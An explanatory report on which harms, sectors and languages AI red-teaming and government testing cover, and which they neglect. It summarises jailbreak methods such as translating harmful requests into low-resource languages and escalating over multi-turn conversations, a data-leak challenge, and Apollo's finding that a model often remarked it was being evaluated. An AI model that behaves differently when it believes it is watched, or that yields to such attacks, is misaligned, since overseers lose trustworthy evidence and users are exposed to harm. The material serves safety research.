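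Outside specialists may also have worked on these subjects without being named in the card. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* describes three forms of collaboration. Independent evaluations cover areas such as biosecurity, cybersecurity, AI self-improvement and scheming (a model secretly pursuing aims of its own). Outsiders also review OpenAI's methods, and subject experts try the model on tasks from their own work. A doctor or lawyer could take part in the third, but the examples of independent evaluation all concern catastrophic harm.

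OpenAI's tests for factual errors show how a method of choosing test cases can cause a domain to be overlooked. OpenAI took conversations in which ChatGPT users had flagged a mistake and checked whether the new model repeated it. This finds real errors with little effort, but only those that somebody noticed. A programmer discovers within minutes that code does not run, but someone who misses a benefit because a chatbot wrongly said they were ineligible may never find out, so that conversation is unlikely to enter the test set.

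Biology gets far more specialist attention. PhD-level virologists wrote and reviewed 322 of the questions OpenAI used. Other scientists wrote up 52 laboratory procedures from their own work and devised three problems for each, and 12 more attempted the problems as a human baseline. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) reports that OpenAI added a laboratory simulation from Sequitur Research and 21 unpublished experimental results from seven academics for GPT-6.2 Astra.

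Outside testers do little to change these priorities, because the developer decides who gets access. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) explains that outside evaluation depends on companies' voluntary cooperation. By September, Anthropic and OpenAI were expanding their work with outside evaluators, but Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, reported many open questions about the evaluators' independence and the state of the science. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then said that outside researchers would get "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot programme much more restrictive. Even full access would not change what a group specialises in, so a biosecurity group would still test biology.

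### How context and users drop out

The people who build red-teaming datasets make narrower choices that matter just as much. For *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026) interviewed 22 practitioners who create, reuse or evaluate such datasets. Some treated red teaming as exploration and others as classification, depending partly on their professional background. Their motives also varied, with some wanting to study the tricks people already use to get round safeguards and others wanting to fill a technical or regulatory gap.

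The researchers conclude that the way practitioners think about risk leads them to overlook context, the type of interaction and the particular user. They trace this partly to red teaming's origins in security, where the danger usually comes from an attacker, so testers have little reason to ask who the ordinary users are.

A dataset made up of prompts with clear safe or unsafe labels will tend to contain requests for bomb-making instructions rather than questions about medication, even if its makers care about both. Those requests are much easier to label because a model should refuse them whoever asks. But a labeller cannot classify "Can I stop taking these tablets?" without knowing who is asking and why, since stopping is harmless if the tablets are for hay fever and possibly fatal if they prevent seizures.

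Testing with a single prompt also misses how a conversation develops. The interviews showed that risks can build up over several exchanges, and that red teaming was more social and interactive than practitioners used to benchmarks had expected. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues want tests to reflect the setting where people use a model, and want domain experts to help define harm.

They also argue that current practice favours risks that are easy to measure, that matter for complying with regulations, or that have caused public controversy. This resembles what company staff told Reuel and colleagues about bias and environmental testing. The two studies support each other, but 22 people can explain how a choice comes about without showing how common it is. Wan and Alvarado Garcia also led the review of 76 red-teaming papers, so that review and this study are not independent evidence.

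Microsoft's experience suggests that a red team can have its roots in security and still consider ordinary users. Its AI red team dates from 2018 and had carried out more than 80 operations on over 100 products by October 2024. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) draws eight lessons from this work. The first is to understand what a system can do and where people will use it. The team starts with the real-world damage a failure could cause and works backwards to how the failure might happen.

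Their example is a single model that one customer uses for creative writing and another uses to summarise patient records. Its abilities are the same in both settings, but a mistake in the second could do far more harm. They add that a system can be dangerous without being particularly advanced. OpenAI's early test results would not reveal either problem, because they show what a model can do rather than where people will use it.

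Starting from where a system will be used also shows which tests to skip. A small model may know too little about weapons to help anyone build one, so the team can test something else instead. Red-teamers can also imitate people who mean no harm, and Bullwinkel and colleagues include typical chatbot users who run into a failure by accident.

Microsoft's approach has limits. The team defines safety harms as illegal and harmful content, such as hate speech, violence, self-harm and child abuse, a definition that doesn't easily cover errors such as giving someone the wrong deadline for a benefits claim. Bullwinkel and colleagues classify their operations as safety or security and their products as models or systems, so their paper doesn't show how many operations involved health care or public services. Microsoft also builds many of the products it tests, so it can ask the product team whether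 a model will summarise patient records. A developer that sells access to a general model may never learn what its customers are building.

### The argument for concentrating

One good reason for developers to put catastrophic harm first is that nobody can safely learn from mistakes in this area. Airlines became safer partly because investigators studied each crash and fixed what went wrong. Stelling and colleagues argue that this approach may not work for AI-enabled biological weapons or a loss of control over autonomous systems, because the harm could be global or irreversible. If a company discovers after release that its model gives bad advice about benefits, it can correct the model for the next person, but fixing a model would not stop an epidemic that had already begun.

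Very few people can do this testing. When SecureBio gave 36 experts a set of virology questions, they averaged 22.1%. GPT-6 Astra scored 55.8%. Only a small group of specialists could tell whether such a model's answer to a hard question was correct, let alone dangerous. Ahmad and colleagues warned in 2024 that testers would need more knowledge as models improved. By contrast, a trained adviser can check a benefits deadline, and sometimes a government website is enough.

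Some tests also require access that only the developer can give. SecureBio used a version of GPT-6.2 Astra without its biological safeguards, which OpenAI has not released to anyone else, and AISI used versions with their cyber safeguards turned off. Publishing such tests in full, or letting more people run them, could help an attacker. Hospitals and banks can't do this work and have no good reason to want the access.

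The developer is also often the only one that can fix the problem. SecureBio got access to GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October, three weeks before its release, and sent OpenAI its first findings four days later. The model rarely refused requests in one of the misuse tests when the separate filters around it were turned off. OpenAI then supplied an updated version that refused all of them, a fix no deployer could have made. Versions with full safeguards had refused throughout, so the weakness was limited to one layer of protection.

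Even where developers concentrate their testing, they don't have more evidence than they need. Apollo Research had three days to test GPT-6 Astra, two of them with access to its reasoning. At the highest reasoning setting, about half of the samples contained a remark by the model that it was being evaluated. Because of these remarks and the short testing period, Apollo considered the model's low rates of misbehaviour weak evidence of how it would act elsewhere. Kaur also found that test suites are far too small to rule out rare catastrophes. Moving testers from sabotage to tenancy law would weaken sabotage testing that is already limited.

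Finally, other organisations may be better placed to deal with ordinary harms. A bank knows its customers and what its chatbot can do to their accounts, and a medicines regulator knows which errors kill patients. Miriam Vogel, who runs the non-profit EqualAI, told Axios that most people interact with AI through companies such as banks, social media platforms and news organisations. If so, most people's risk depends partly on those companies' choices. Developers also can't test every possible use in advance.

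### What the argument leaves uncovered

The last of these reasons fails when there is no separate deployer between the developer and the user. Someone who asks ChatGPT about a welfare benefit is using OpenAI's own product, which no bank, clinic or advice charity has checked. OpenAI is both developer and deployer here, so leaving everyday harms to deployers would mean leaving them to OpenAI, which is the opposite of what the argument recommends.

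Even where there is a deployer, it may be unable to do the testing. Microsoft has had a specialist team since 2018, but a town council that buys a chatbot for its housing office probably has nobody who has red-teamed anything, and it cannot retrain the model if it finds a fault. Kennedy and colleagues argue that many deployers trust the developer to have done the testing. If the developer is relying on them to do it, neither will test the housing advice. Regulators may know housing law well but have no right to examine a model before its release.

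Testing by the developer can also be more efficient. If a general model confuses two kinds of tenancy, a thousand deployers might each have to discover the fault, while one fix to the model would help them all. This applies best to mistakes that come from the model itself, since a developer could not have found a fault in the council's own instructions or records.

Frequent moderate harms can also add up to a large one. Suppose that 20 million people a year ask a chatbot about benefits and that 1% of them lose $500 because of a wrong answer, for a total of $100 million a year. The expected loss from a $200 billion catastrophe would be the same if the chatbot added a 1-in-2,000 chance of it each year. At 1 in 200, the expected loss from the catastrophe would be ten times larger than the loss from benefits mistakes, and at 1 in 20,000 it would be a tenth as large. If twenty domains each had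 losses as large as those from benefits, the total would be $2 billion a year and the break-even chance would be 1 in 100.

These numbers are invented, and nobody has reliable ones. The case for concentration will seem overwhelming to someone who puts the annual chance of catastrophe at several per cent but not to someone who puts it at one in a million, so it depends on probability as well as severity.

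The shortage of expert testers is a weaker argument for concentrating on catastrophic harm than it first appears, because different kinds of testing need different experts. Hiring a welfare adviser to test benefits advice doesn't reduce the number of virologists available to test for weapons help. The two kinds of testing do compete for money, staff time and the days before a release. The competition for days is the most serious, but a developer can partly avoid it. Tests for weapons help have to come before release, because the damage could be permanent. Most tests of benefits advice could start on an older model and continue after release, though some people would get bad advice in the meantime.

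Concentrating on a fixed list also has a drawback for people who care only about catastrophe, because testers could miss a catastrophic risk that isn't on the list. Stelling and colleagues found almost no commitments to search for unknown risks. Open-ended testing in ordinary settings might reveal such a risk early. For example, red-teamers working on GPT-4o's voice feature discovered that it sometimes imitated the user's voice without being asked, which could help fraudsters. OpenAI responded with new safeguards and tests.

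The case for concentrating on catastrophic harm is therefore strongest for testing that needs dangerous access or rare expertise and must be finished before release. It gives a developer little reason to leave advice on benefits, housing or medication untested in a chatbot it offers directly to the public.

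## Government attention by sector, compared with expert ratings of risk

If developers leave everyday advice untested, governments could test it themselves or require someone else to. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to showing which domains receive official attention. The September study, from MIT's AI Risk Initiative, covers 684 US federal documents on AI, including laws, bills, executive orders and agency guidance. It compares how often each of 14 economic sectors appears in them with how vulnerable 272 experts consider that sector to be. It contains no red teaming, benchmarks or other evaluations of AI systems.

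### Which sectors appear in federal documents

The documents come from CSET's archive of AI policy, and each had its last major activity, such as being proposed or enacted, between January 2020 and 20 January 2026. An AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, scored every document on each of the 14 sectors and on 24 risks, such as fraud or loss of privacy. A score of 1 meant the document did not mention the sector or risk, 2 meant it did so briefly, and 3 required it to describe specific governance measures, usually over several sentences.

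Hung and colleagues calculate two figures from these scores. Breadth is the share of the 684 documents that mention a sector or risk, and depth is the share of those documents that scored 3. For example, 93 documents mention finance and insurance, a breadth of 14%, and 36 of those discuss it in detail, a depth of 39%.

| Sector | Documents mentioning it | Share of all 684 | Documents with detailed measures |
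|---|---|---|---|
| National security | 415 | 61% | 282 |
| Public administration | 392 | 57% | 269 |
| Scientific services | 392 | 57% | 161 |
| Information | 310 | 45% | 139 |
| Education | 220 | 32% | 52 |
| Professional and technical services, including law | 192 | 28% | 27 |
| Health care and social assistance | 170 | 25% | 67 |
| Finance and insurance | 93 | 14% | 36 |

National security appears in more than four times as many documents as finance, and is covered in detail in almost eight times as many. Education appears more often than health care but usually only in passing. Legal services are covered in detail even less often, since the whole group of professions they belong to gets detailed treatment in only 27 documents.

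Public administration's high count, 392 mentions, is weak evidence of attention to risks to the public. The federal government writes many documents to instruct its own agencies, and one on how an agency should buy software would presumably count. The sector also includes the offices that run public programmes, but the documents may not consider harms such as a chatbot giving a claimant the wrong appeal deadline.

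Security vulnerabilities in AI systems appear in 332 federal documents, false or misleading information in 91, and overreliance and unsafe use, which includes trusting a chatbot in a medical emergency, in 82. Only 24 of those 82 describe measures in any detail. Federal documents therefore emphasize attackers, as does red teaming, which took that emphasis from computer security.

### How the experts rated the sectors

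The vulnerability ratings come from a separate survey that Saeri, Graham and colleagues ran between September and November 2025 and reported in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026). They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's ratings and reasons, and can then change their answers. Of the 272 experts, 214 completed all three rounds. The experts rated each sector's vulnerability to each risk from 1 (not at all vulnerable) to 5 (extremely vulnerable).

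Experts rated information, finance and national security as the most vulnerable sectors, and hotels and restaurants as among the least. Finance had a median rating of 5 for 17 of the 24 risks. Health care had high ratings for loss of privacy, discrimination and overreliance.

These experts specialise in AI risk. To qualify, they needed either two years in a relevant job, such as at an AI laboratory or policy institute, or three substantial contributions to research or policy on AI risk. They did not need experience working in a hospital or a bank. They rated only the risks they said they knew about, so between 34 and 163 people rated each one. Of the full panel, 79% came from Europe or North America. Commonwealth Bank of Australia paid for the survey and reviewed its design. Saeri and colleagues state that the bank had no influence on the data or analysis, but the funding is still relevant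 because finance ranks so high.

The experts also estimated how severe the harm from each risk would be over five years if governments and organisations carried on as usual. On a five-point scale, dangerous AI capabilities averaged 3.49 and false or misleading information, which covers unintended mistakes, averaged 3.44. The difference was larger for the chance of catastrophic harm, such as more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, which the experts put at 21.5% for dangerous capabilities and 12.8% for false information.

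The percentages deserve caution, because the panel had no record of accurate forecasting, and specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do. The survey also only partly supports the case for more testing of everyday advice. Overreliance and unsafe use ranked 20th for severity, but eighth when the experts named the risks that worried them most.

The experts agreed more about who is exposed and who should act. They rated users and affected members of the public as highly or extremely vulnerable to nearly every risk, and assigned the most responsibility to developers of general-purpose models and to governments. One expert compared developers with social media platforms, which can limit misinformation more effectively than individual users can. This is a reason not to leave ordinary harms mainly to deployers.

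### The divergence score

To compare the ratings with the documents, Hung and colleagues first rescale each rating to run from 0 to 1, by subtracting 1 and dividing by 4. They then subtract the sector's share of the documents on that risk:

divergence = (rating − 1) / 4 − share of the risk's documents that mention the sector

Finance has a rating of 5 for fraud, which is rescaled to 1. Of the 160 documents that cover fraud, 20% mention finance, so the divergence is 1 − 0.20 = 0.80. A sector with a rating of 3 and the same share of documents would have a divergence of 0.50 − 0.20 = 0.30.

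The risk here is that people will use AI to cheat others, for example by impersonating a bank official. A high score therefore does not show that anyone has neglected to test banks' own chatbots. The most relevant test might be whether a general model will help write a scam.

The paper's appendix also swaps the definition of fraud with that of weapons and cyberattacks. The mistake may be only in the table, but if Claude worked from the swapped definitions, the 20% would describe documents about weapons and cyberattacks.

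Hung and colleagues calculate an overall score for each sector from its 24 divergences, one for each risk, by squaring them, averaging the squares and taking the square root. This gives large mismatches extra weight. A sector with a divergence of 0.4 on every risk would score 0.4, while one with 0.8 on half the risks and 0 on the rest would score 0.57, although both have a simple average of 0.4. Finance has the highest overall score.

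Squaring also removes the minus sign from a negative divergence, which occurs when a sector gets more attention than its vulnerability would suggest. A high overall score could therefore come partly from excess attention. Excess attention can hardly explain finance's position, because its ratings are mostly at the maximum and it appears in fewer than 30% of the documents in every broad group of risks.

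A second version of the score accounts for depth by replacing the sector's share with the geometric mean of that share and the depth (the square root of their product), with depth adjusted to be at least 0.1. Finance's divergence on fraud would then be 0.86 if none of the documents that mention both went into detail, and 0.55 if all of them did. Finance and health care have the highest overall scores on this version, but health care swaps places with national security when the minimum depth is 0.05.

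Hung and colleagues intend the scores only for ranking sectors. Neither version measures the size of a gap in regulation, because a sector rated 5 could score 0 on a risk only if every document on that risk mentioned the sector, and not every document on fraud needs to discuss hospitals. Almost all the scores are positive for this reason. One risk, the welfare of AI systems, appears in no document and so raises every sector's score. Leaving it out changes the order slightly, but finance stays at the top of the first version.

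### Why a low count is not a lack of rules

The archive leaves out state laws, as well as general laws that apply to AI without naming it. A bank that uses a chatbot to sell loans still has to obey lending law, and a hospital is still liable for negligence. Finance and medicine were heavily regulated long before chatbots, so legislators may have had less reason to write new rules for them.

The 684 documents also include bills that never passed, and each document has equal weight, so a section of a law on flood forecasting that names AI as a possible research priority counts as much as a major executive order. Before Claude classified the full set, the underlying project compared several AI models with human reviewers on only six documents, so small differences may not be reliable. But only a very large number of errors could explain the difference between 93 documents and 415.

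Finance and health care get less attention in AI-specific federal policy than experts' ratings would suggest. Hung and colleagues did not record which documents require testing, so their data do not show whether anyone tests AI systems in those sectors. The remits of the government institutes that test AI systems are more direct evidence of that.

### What the British and American institutes test

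Britain's AI Security Institute divides its work into six risk domains, which the law firm Burges Salmon lists as cyber misuse, science that could be misused, criminal misuse, autonomous systems, societal resilience and influence on people. These are mostly types of risk rather than sectors. Medicine, law and housing have no heading of their own, although societal resilience, which concerns the effects of AI as its use spreads through society, could include them.

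AISI prioritizes risks that could cause severe and widespread harm or threaten national security, and those that the most advanced models make worse. It also considers which solutions it is well placed to deliver. It withholds some of its methods and research aims because they are sensitive, so its public list may be incomplete.

With roughly 100 staff, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) is one of the largest government efforts of its kind. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that AISI has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested, including ways to obtain instructions for chemical and biological weapons. Some of its work concerns ordinary users. In June 2026 it published RealityTest, a benchmark of whether a system admits to being an AI when asked. The benchmark covers both text and speech, and uses five languages.

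The American institute has a narrower remit and a new name. It was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) until the Trump administration began replacing "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in official language, a change that Dinner (2026) describes at NASA in *'We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself'*. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the institute makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations of abilities that may threaten national security, focusing on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". It also assesses foreign models, including for hidden backdoors.

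In May 2026 the centre signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that let it evaluate models before and after release. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, developers often supply versions with weakened safeguards or none, and staff from across government can take part. Evaluators with this access could easily test a model's answers about insulin doses, but the centre's stated purpose doesn't call for such tests.

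Its recent work follows the same priorities. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) is draft guidance, open for comment until 22 February 2027, on measuring uplift, meaning how much a model adds to what people can already do. The centre also has a role in the administration's framework for testing advanced models before deployment. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three of the centre's senior officials would move closer to the president's staff, which would suggest that the centre is not about to take up consumer advice.

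NIST lists a memorandum with the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for the federal government, on evaluating AI systems at the point of purchase. This could bring government attention closer to everyday uses of AI, because an evaluator at that stage can know which office will use a system and for what. Agencies could use such evaluations to look for wrong answers about tax or benefits as well as security faults, though the memorandum doesn't show that they will.

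### What EU law requires of developers and deployers

EU law has one set of duties for developers of the most capable general models, whatever people use them for, and a separate set for AI systems intended for particular high-risk uses, such as choosing whom to hire.

Emmerson and colleagues explain that Article 55 of the AI Act requires developers to evaluate the most capable models, those with systemic risk, and to include adversarial testing in the evaluation. The Act's definition of systemic risk includes large-scale effects on public health, safety and fundamental rights, but the Act does not specify which tests would provide good evidence.

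The Code of Practice narrows this down by requiring developers that sign it to always assess four specified risks, including CBRN weapons and loss of control. They must also look for other systemic risks, and could decide that bad medical advice on a huge scale is one, but the Code does not require them to reach that conclusion.

The Code also requires signatories to arrange for qualified, independent outsiders to evaluate the model for each systemic risk, in addition to the company's own staff. A developer is exempt if it can show that the model is about as safe as, or safer than, one that has already been through the process, or if it searched early for suitable evaluators and found none. In the second case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. This commitment is firmer than the voluntary arrangements in Britain and the United States, but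 it still sends outside evaluators mainly to the four risks that already attract most of them.

The Act's duties for high-risk uses come much closer to covering the neglected settings. The law firm Cooley lists employment decisions, education, law enforcement, credit and insurance, biometrics and critical infrastructure among the uses covered. Systems for these uses must be accurate and robust, and must resist outsiders' attempts to alter how they behave. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks digital regulation, cites data tampering and inputs designed to cause mistakes as examples. The Act does not prescribe red teaming for these systems, although a provider could hardly show that a system resists attack without attacking it. The Act instead requires testing against measures and thresholds that the provider has defined in advance, which is closer to benchmarking.

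These duties do not apply yet. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, took effect in summer 2026 and moved the date for the listed uses from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, as Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports. The duties start in 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law. In December 2026, a company selling software that ranks job applicants in Europe still has a year before it must meet the Act's testing requirements. The supplier of the general-purpose model it uses has had duties under the Act since August 2025.

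The list may also change. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) describes draft European Commission guidelines on which systems count as high-risk, and a review of whether the list needs updating.

The list currently covers mostly AI that helps organisations make decisions about people. A system that scores creditworthiness is high-risk, while one that detects financial fraud is exempt, as the trade body Leaseurope notes. A system that a public authority uses to decide who qualifies for a benefit is also high-risk. But a general chatbot has no such intended purpose, so the duties for high-risk systems would not normally apply when a claimant asks it whether to appeal. A wrong answer could cost the claimant as much as a wrong decision by the authority.

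### Whether sector regulators require adversarial testing

Regulators of particular industries do ask for adversarial testing, but mostly to find security faults.

In 2023, the US Food and Drug Administration issued final guidance on cybersecurity for medical devices. It recommends that manufacturers applying to sell a device include penetration tests, in which testers try to break into it, and describe how independent and expert the testers were, how long they worked and what they found. This guidance is unusually specific about the people doing the testing, and guidance on clinical red teaming could include similar detail. But penetration testers look for security faults, such as a way to take over an insulin pump, and a chatbot that confidently recommends the wrong dose may have none. A general chatbot that nobody markets for diagnosis or treatment will also usually fall outside the rules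 for devices.

Finance has a stricter requirement. Under the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, banks and other financial firms selected by authorities must undergo threat-led penetration testing, normally at least once every three years. This is red teaming in the original security sense, in which testers imitate real attackers' methods against the firm's live systems. The tests could cover an AI system that supports an important function, and testers might well try to extract customers' data through a chatbot, but they have no duty to check whether it misleads customers, for example about a late spouse's pension.

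In education, England's Department for Education comes closer to testing what a system tells its users. In January 2025 it published safety expectations for generative AI products in schools and colleges. Products should resist pupils' attempts to get round their safeguards, and suppliers should test them with a diverse and realistic range of users and uses, and test new versions before release. To cover a realistic range, a supplier would need to include pupils who misunderstand an answer as well as those trying to obtain forbidden material. These expectations for suppliers and schools do not create a legal duty to red-team, and they concern products that schools provide. Pupils who use a general chatbot at home depend on whatever testing its developer chose to do.

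## Experiments in languages and cultures that standard tests leave out

Most safety tests are in English. Röttger and colleagues surveyed 144 safety datasets and found that 113 of them (78%) were only in English, according to Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani's *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (2026). In 2025, Yong and colleagues reviewed nearly 300 publications on language model safety and found that the gap between English and other languages was still growing. Both surveys cover published research and datasets, so they don't show how much red teaming developers do privately in other languages.

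African languages get especially little attention. For *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026), Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues searched roughly 1,500 papers and kept 50 relevant ones. They name only three safety benchmarks for African languages, but they searched only for studies written in English and may have missed local work. More benchmarks are appearing. *SomaliBench Eval* (2026) measures whether models refuse harmful requests in Somali as they do in English, and a native speaker checked some of the results. *AfriGuard* (2026) cites a new African benchmark called TukaBench.

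Even a test in English may miss many people who speak a form of English. In *Safe at the Margins*, Lim, Khoo and colleagues (2025) studied Singlish, a creole spoken in Singapore that draws on Malay, Tamil and several Chinese dialects. They built unsafe prompts from posts on local forums, and Llama 3-8B gave toxic replies to 47% of them.

### Translated attacks and longer conversations

In 2023, Yong and colleagues translated harmful requests into low-resource languages and got past GPT-4's safeguards 79% of the time, compared with less than 15% for high-resource languages.

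Singhania, Dupuy and colleagues at Amazon (2025) automated this kind of attack in *Multi-lingual Multi-turn Automated Red Teaming for LLMs*. Their method, MM-ART, starts with a harmful request in English from one of seven risk categories, such as self-injury or misinformation. Software translates the request, sends it to the model under test and translates the reply back into English, so that an attacking model can write a follow-up. After five exchanges, another AI model checks whether any reply was unsafe. The researchers tested six models in seven languages.

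They report up to 195% more failures in non-English conversations than in single-turn English ones. That comparison is between the fifth turn in Japanese and the first turn in English, so both the language and the number of turns differ. Their results for the four larger models make it possible to separate the two effects.

| Language | Attack success after one turn | Attack success after five turns |
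|---|---|---|
| English | 21% | 36% |
| Japanese | 34% | 62% |

Switching to Japanese raised the success rate by 62%, continuing in English for five turns raised it by 71%, and doing both raised it by 195%. A developer that tested only longer English conversations would therefore find many of the weaknesses behind the combined increase, but would miss that the success rate in five-turn conversations was 62% in Japanese, compared with 36% in English.

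Japanese had the worst results of the seven languages, though it is hardly a low-resource language. Four of the six models were Llama models, which answer in Japanese even though Meta does not officially support it. A company that tests only the languages it supports can miss failures that its users will find. Single-turn tests can also miss differences between languages. German looked about as safe as English after one turn, but its attack success rate was seven points higher after five.

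The choice of judge changed the figures enormously. When Singhania and colleagues replaced Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Llama Guard 3, a model trained to flag unsafe text, the average success rate fell to 11%, a quarter to a fifth of what it had been. Their manual review suggested that Llama Guard was missing many unsafe replies. Both judges found languages with non-Latin scripts less safe, so the pattern is more reliable than any of the percentages. (The published average of 68% for those languages leaves out Arabic. With Arabic it is 65%.)

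### A laptop experiment and its statistics

Gaikwad (2026), an independent researcher in Bengaluru, ran a much cheaper test for *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation*, taking about two hours on a consumer computer. Gaikwad put 75 harmful requests from HarmBench to Llama 3.1 8B in English and in machine translations into Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog. A small classifier labelled 35 of the 375 replies to the translated requests unsafe (9.3%), and none of the 75 replies to the English ones.

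The test originally had 100 requests. Gaikwad dropped 25 about copyright because the model would reproduce English song lyrics but couldn't write Yoruba well enough to do the same. Including them would have made English look less safe for a reason unrelated to safeguards.

Gaikwad calls the experiment an existence proof, and it can't show much more than that. No speaker of the five languages checked the labels. Gaikwad treats 9.3% as a lower bound because machine translation loses the slang and religious references that people use in real attacks. But a classifier can also mistake a garbled reply for a harmful one, which would raise the figure. The model dates from 2024 and is tiny by current standards, so its results are weak evidence about the chatbots most people use.

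Gaikwad reports a p-value of 0.0013, meaning that chance would produce such a lopsided result about once in 770 tries if language made no difference. But the test overstates the evidence because it treats the 375 translated requests as independent, when they are 75 requests each translated into five languages. A request that gets past the model in Swahili may well do so in Bengali too, and the 35 unsafe replies could come from as few as ten requests.

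Comparing one language at a time with English avoids this problem. Eight requests got an unsafe reply in Swahili but not in English, and none got one only in English. If the two languages were equally safe, all eight unsafe replies would be in Swahili by chance 1 time in 256. For Tagalog, which has five such requests, the chance is 1 in 32. The difference is probably real, but the evidence for any one language is weaker than the pooled figure suggests.

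A much larger test of the same model supports Gaikwad's conclusion. Krasnodębska and colleagues used 1,400 harmful prompts in each of 12 European languages. AI models wrote the prompts directly in each language instead of translating them from English. Llama 3.1 8B gave unsafe replies to 0.6% of the English prompts, 2.3% of the Polish ones and 34.6% of the Latvian ones. The 70-billion-parameter version gave unsafe replies to 3.3% of the English prompts and 5.6% of the Latvian ones. Most of the gap had disappeared, partly because the larger model was less safe in English. Small models still matter because a clinic or school with little money may choose one that it can run on its own computers.

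### Harms that local experts added

A translated benchmark can show whether a model refuses a familiar request in another language, but not what speakers of that language would have asked about. HarmBench doesn't include, for example, a request from a woman in Ibadan who wants to combine a market painkiller with her father's tablets.

To collect local questions, Google's Amplify Initiative enlisted 155 experts in Ghana, Kenya, Malawi, Nigeria, South Africa and Uganda, including health workers, teachers, lawyers and religious leaders. They wrote 8,091 adversarial queries in seven languages. Abdullahi, Mgonzo and colleagues used some of the English queries to build *UbuntuGuard* (2026). From each query, AI models generated a safety policy suited to the setting and a conversation between a user and a chatbot.

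The benchmark tests guardrails, the separate filters that decide whether a conversation is safe. According to Gaikwad, filters developed mainly for English became much less accurate on material fully in African languages, and English benchmarks overstated how safe the filters were. This is good evidence about filters, but it doesn't show how often a chatbot would give a Ghanaian patient dangerous advice. The experts wrote only the starting questions, and the AI-written conversations may have lost some of the local detail that made those questions valuable.

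The *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report* (IMDA, 2025) describes an exercise that IMDA, Singapore's media and technology regulator, ran with Humane Intelligence in late 2024. The organizers invited 54 specialists in subjects such as linguistics and sociology from nine Asian countries to test four models for bias. In workshops beforehand, the specialists decided which prejudices mattered most in their countries. India's group added caste, and Vietnam's and Thailand's groups both chose prejudice about which part of the country someone comes from. Neither caste nor home region is among the nine characteristics in the bias benchmark BBQ.

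The participants acted as ordinary users instead of attackers. In half a day, they found 1,335 responses that trained annotators accepted as biased, and 86% of these took only one prompt. Some of the bias would get past a filter for slurs. For example, when asked in Mandarin to describe a Chinese family's weekend, a model wrote that the father took the children to a national park and the mother cooked dinner. When told in Hindi that a man was dirty, a model suggested that he might be a sewer cleaner.

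Annotators upheld 67.2% of the responses that participants flagged in regional languages and 49.2% of those in English. These figures cover only flagged responses, so they don't measure how often attacks succeeded. The annotators also differed, with IMDA's staff and associates scoring the English responses and a separate annotator for each country scoring those in the regional language. Participants may have been better at spotting bias in their own languages. IMDA acknowledges that fluency affected the results and treats them only as indicative.

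IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026) describes a second challenge, in which more than 80 participants from 14 countries tried to get simulated apps to leak protected data. One participant needed over an hour and 58 techniques to succeed in English, but succeeded at once in Khmer with a simple question. This is one person's experience with one app, and the second attempt may have been easier after the first success. But the pattern seems to have been general, since GovInsider's *Tricking GenAI chatbot with sweet talk* reports that the full study found these weaknesses more pronounced in regional languages.

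The second challenge covered more countries, but it tested for leaked secrets, which are the same kind of harm across countries, so participants had less opportunity to add local concerns such as caste.

### Joint tests by government institutes

The international network of government institutes has published three joint testing exercises, two of which compared languages. The earlier of the two, reported in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026), tested two open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages. The institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts covering crime, privacy, intellectual property and attempts to override a model's instructions. Human annotators then checked the replies.

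The models were somewhat less safe in other languages than in English, but the gap was usually within 10 to 15%. It did not follow the amount of text available in a language, since Mandarin and Japanese, which have plenty, also lagged. English was sometimes worse. For example, on privacy, the share of acceptable replies was lower in English than in the best other language, by about 8 points for one model and 14 points for the other.

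Canada's team translated prompts into Hong Kong Cantonese but judged the replies by the laws and customs that apply to Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. Under those standards, some supposedly malicious requests were no longer malicious. Human annotators disagreed with the AI judge on 18.9% of Japanese replies and 15% of Telugu ones, often because the judge accepted a reply that began with a warning and then gave the harmful information.

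The next exercise tested AI agents, which can use tools such as email and banking software. In *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*, Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave two agents 156 tasks in each of nine languages to see whether they would commit fraud or leak sensitive information. One agent passed an average of 46% of the tasks and the other 23%. Pass rates were slightly higher in English overall, but only because of the first agent, and they followed no consistent pattern across languages.

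These scores mix safety with competence. An agent could fail a harmless task by refusing it or by using a tool incorrectly. In English, the agent failed about 30% of harmless tasks because it couldn't carry them out. A difference in scores between languages could therefore come from an agent's poor grasp of Telugu or a mistranslated tool as easily as from weak safeguards.

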